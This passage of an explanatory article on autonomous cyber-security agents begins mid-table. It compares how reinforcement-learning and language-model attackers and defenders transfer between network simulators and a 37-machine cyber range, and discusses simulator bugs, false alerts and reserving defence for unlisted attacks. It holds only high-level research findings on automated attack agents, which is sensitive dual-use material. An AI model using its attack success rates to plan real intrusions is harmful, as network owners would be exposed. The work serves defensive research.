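| Reinforcement learner reading a text description | 0% |
| Reinforcement learners using 12 numerical features | 2–3% |
| Learner allowed to practise on the new network | 40% |
| Learner that replaces addresses with machine roles | 65.5% |
| Language model | 95% |

The learner that read a text description had won every episode on all five training versions. It converted each description into a vector, and the addresses influenced that vector so much that identical situations looked unrelated when the addresses changed. But addresses in the input can't be the whole explanation, because the learners with 12 numerical features received no addresses and still won only 2–3% of episodes, compared with 25–35% when they trained and tested on the same version.

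If an owner renumbered the network and retested it with the first learner, the defence would appear perfect, but the language model would still get through 95% of the time. A trained attacker's failure on a new network is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe.

A comparison between types of attacker on one network also may not hold on another. *No One Architecture Fits All* (October 2026) tested attackers with two levels, a planner that sets goals and an executor that picks actions. In each attacker, the two levels were either both reinforcement learners or both language models. The researchers ran three attackers of each type for 200 episodes per network against trained defenders, and counted an episode as a success if the attacker disrupted at least one host. On a CyberWheel network of 100 hosts, the best reinforcement learner succeeded in 81.0% of episodes and the best language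 model in 50.5%. On 1,010 hosts, the figures were 0.0% and 55.0%.

Size may not be the reason for the reversal. The larger network also had no connections between subnets, its episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100, and it had a different trained defender. The reinforcement learners appear to have trained separately for each network, so the result shows which training method works on which network rather than how well one policy transfers between them. The learners got stuck at gaining full control of a machine. That step doesn't require moving to another subnet, and the best language model completed it in 91% of episodes on the same network.

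In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained policies from CyberWheel to two other simulators by translating each simulator's observations and actions into shared stages of an attack. An attacker that won 99.1% of episodes in CyberWheel won 47.4% in NetSecGame, where random play won 0.2%. In CyberBattleSim, the attacker won none of 20 episodes with the translation alone. It won all 20 after they added a neural network that makes observations from CyberWheel and CyberBattleSim look alike.

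The same addition didn't help in NetSecGame, where the attacker's win rate was 45.2%. Saika and colleagues point out that it cut the gap between home and away results by 70%. But the gap shrank because the attacker got worse at home, where its success rate fell to 60.5%. A small transfer gap is useful to a tester only if the attacker is still strong away from home.

### From a simulator to 37 machines

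Moving from a simulator to a network of real software is harder for defenders. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained two defenders in simulation and ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines. In each episode, an automated attack tool had two hours to spread through the network. In some runs, simulated users also exchanged emails and opened files. A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets.

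At each step, the owner's loss grew with the importance of the machines that the attacker controlled or the defender had disabled. The table gives average losses with users present. The "guided" attacker stayed close to the fastest route to a payroll server, and the "exploratory" one chose targets more randomly.

| Defender | Loss to guided attacker | Loss to exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
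| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Reinforcement learner | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Reinforcement learner trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing worked better than any automated defender. The plain reinforcement learner halved the damage from the attack itself, from 2,883 to 1,435, but added 11,770 in downtime. The human operators did about as well as doing nothing against this attacker and far better than any alternative against the exploratory one, though only five people took part.

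Most of the downtime came from false alerts. The plain learner had trained in a simulator that showed it the attacker's steps directly. On the virtual machines it saw only security logs, and ordinary work could trigger the same alerts as an intrusion. Without simulated users, its loss against the guided attacker was 6,307, less than half the figure in the table. The better learner had trained with a false-alert rate of 1% for each type of attack step, but the measured rate with users was 3.3%. Training with more false alerts might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test a higher rate.

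Nyberg and colleagues also list ways the network differed from the simulator. Some shutdown commands never ran, although the defender's records listed them as completed. An early version of the blocking command also stopped the machine's alerts from reaching the defender. Simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. The attacker's entry machine lacked monitoring software by mistake, so the defender could never fully expel the attacker, although it could in the simulator. The attack tool was faulty for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until a comparison with a defender that did nothing revealed the fault.

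Hicks and colleagues divide such differences into two groups. The virtualisation gap is how far the simulator's machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. The modelling gap arises from how the simulator turns network activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. More realistic machines would narrow the first gap, but a defender that assumes every command succeeds would still make mistakes when one failed.

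### Bugs as false moves

A bug in a simulator can add a move that doesn't exist or disable one that does. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found several such errors in the CAGE Challenge 2 version of CybORG. Some exploits couldn't work on hosts that were supposed to be vulnerable to them. One kind of decoy service carried another's label, and the simulator couldn't remove a third kind from a host. The reward reliably registered only certain kinds of exploit, and the defender's observations missed some intrusions, especially on certain hosts. (CAGE Challenge 4 has a related fault, since it silently drops orders to busy agents.)

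If a bug makes every simulated attack on the web server fail, the defender learns to always monitor the database and loses 1 to a real attacker, as it did when the red agent never learned to attack the web server. A missing penalty has the same effect on training because it also puts a zero in the table.

A bug can also make a good defence look useless. If the simulated monitor never detects attacks on the database, the defender gains nothing by watching the database and may always watch the web server. A real attacker then takes 3 from the database every time, although the real monitor would have detected the attack if the defender had been watching there.

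Errors of this kind are easier to handle than a missing attack, because the attack is already in the table. If no entry is wrong by more than $t$, the double oracle bound still limits the defender's excess loss to $2t$. For the web-server bug, $t=1$ and the actual excess is 0.25. But a tester can use the bound only after measuring the real losses, and could then correct the table instead.

Emerson and colleagues released a corrected simulator and a faster version called MiniCAGE. They say the bugs likely influenced the strategies that defenders learned, but don't report how the corrections change published scores. To check MiniCAGE, they ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders for 500 episodes each and found almost the same rewards as in the original. This agreement doesn't show that either simulator matches a real network. Scripted agents are also less likely than trained ones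 to expose differences between the simulators, because trained agents try many more actions during learning and keep whatever earns reward.

### Preparing for what the model omits

Developers can train on many networks so that a policy can't depend on the details of one. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) trained defenders on between 4 and 1,024 variations of the CAGE Challenge 2 network. They report that just reordering the hosts makes a conventional defender do worse. Their two best designs roughly matched a leading single-network defender on up to 128 variations, and their simplest design did so on up to 16. Performance fell as the number of variations grew.

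They also tried a network of 1,000 hosts, where the defender lost an average of 2.4 points to one scripted attacker and 50.8 to the other. These losses were low partly because the attackers were weak. Ramamurthy and Dhir note that designing a good attacker for a network that large is hard, and the more damaging script reached the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes.

Varying the training conditions helps a defender only with the conditions that the developer varies. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) explains that the defenders on the 37 machines had trained on changing network shapes, attacker policies and entry points. Removing hosts at random made no significant difference to their scores, but false alerts still ruined their scores. Varying a feature isn't always enough to prepare a defender for new values of it, since training on five address ranges didn't prepare most of Ondřej and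 colleagues' learners for a sixth.

Running agents on real software can reveal details that the model omits and nobody thought to vary. Hicks and colleagues advise checking a simulator's observations, actions, changes of state and rewards against emulated or real systems. But emulation is slow. The defenders trained on 2 million simulated steps, which would take almost two years on a single copy of the network at the cyber range's rate of one step every 30 seconds. Emulation is therefore more practical for testing than for training. It doesn't supply missing attacks either, because the attack tool also has a fixed list of actions.

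An owner can instead reserve part of the defence for unlisted attacks. In the network with the forgotten backup server, suppose the defender spends a fraction $r$ of its time monitoring that server and divides the rest optimally between the two listed machines. For $r$ up to 1/3, its worst-case loss is $0.75(1+r)$ on the listed machines and $5(1-r)$ on the server.

| Share reserved | Worst loss on listed machines | Loss on the backup server |
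|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 4.50 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 5/8 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

If an attacker who knows about the server always attacks it, reserving some time lowers the expected loss when the probability of facing such an attacker is above about 13%. This calculation assumes that the defender knows where to look. If the forgotten machine could be any of ten, a reserve of 1/3 covers each with probability 1/30, and the loss falls only from 5 to 4.83. The reserve is better used for measures that work whichever machine is attacked. If offline backups halved the loss from any attack, for example, they would cut it to 2.5 without the defender having to find the machine.

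Researchers have measured the effects of varied training and of moving defenders to emulated machines, but no published test appears to measure such a reserve. CyGym comes closest, since its defender prepares for an exploit it can't see, but that exploit always comes from the distribution the defender was given. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained defenders against one scripted attacker and tested them against another, but both scripts use actions already in the simulator. A direct test would delete one kind of attack from the simulator, train defenders with and without a reserve, then restore the attack and train a red agent that can use it.
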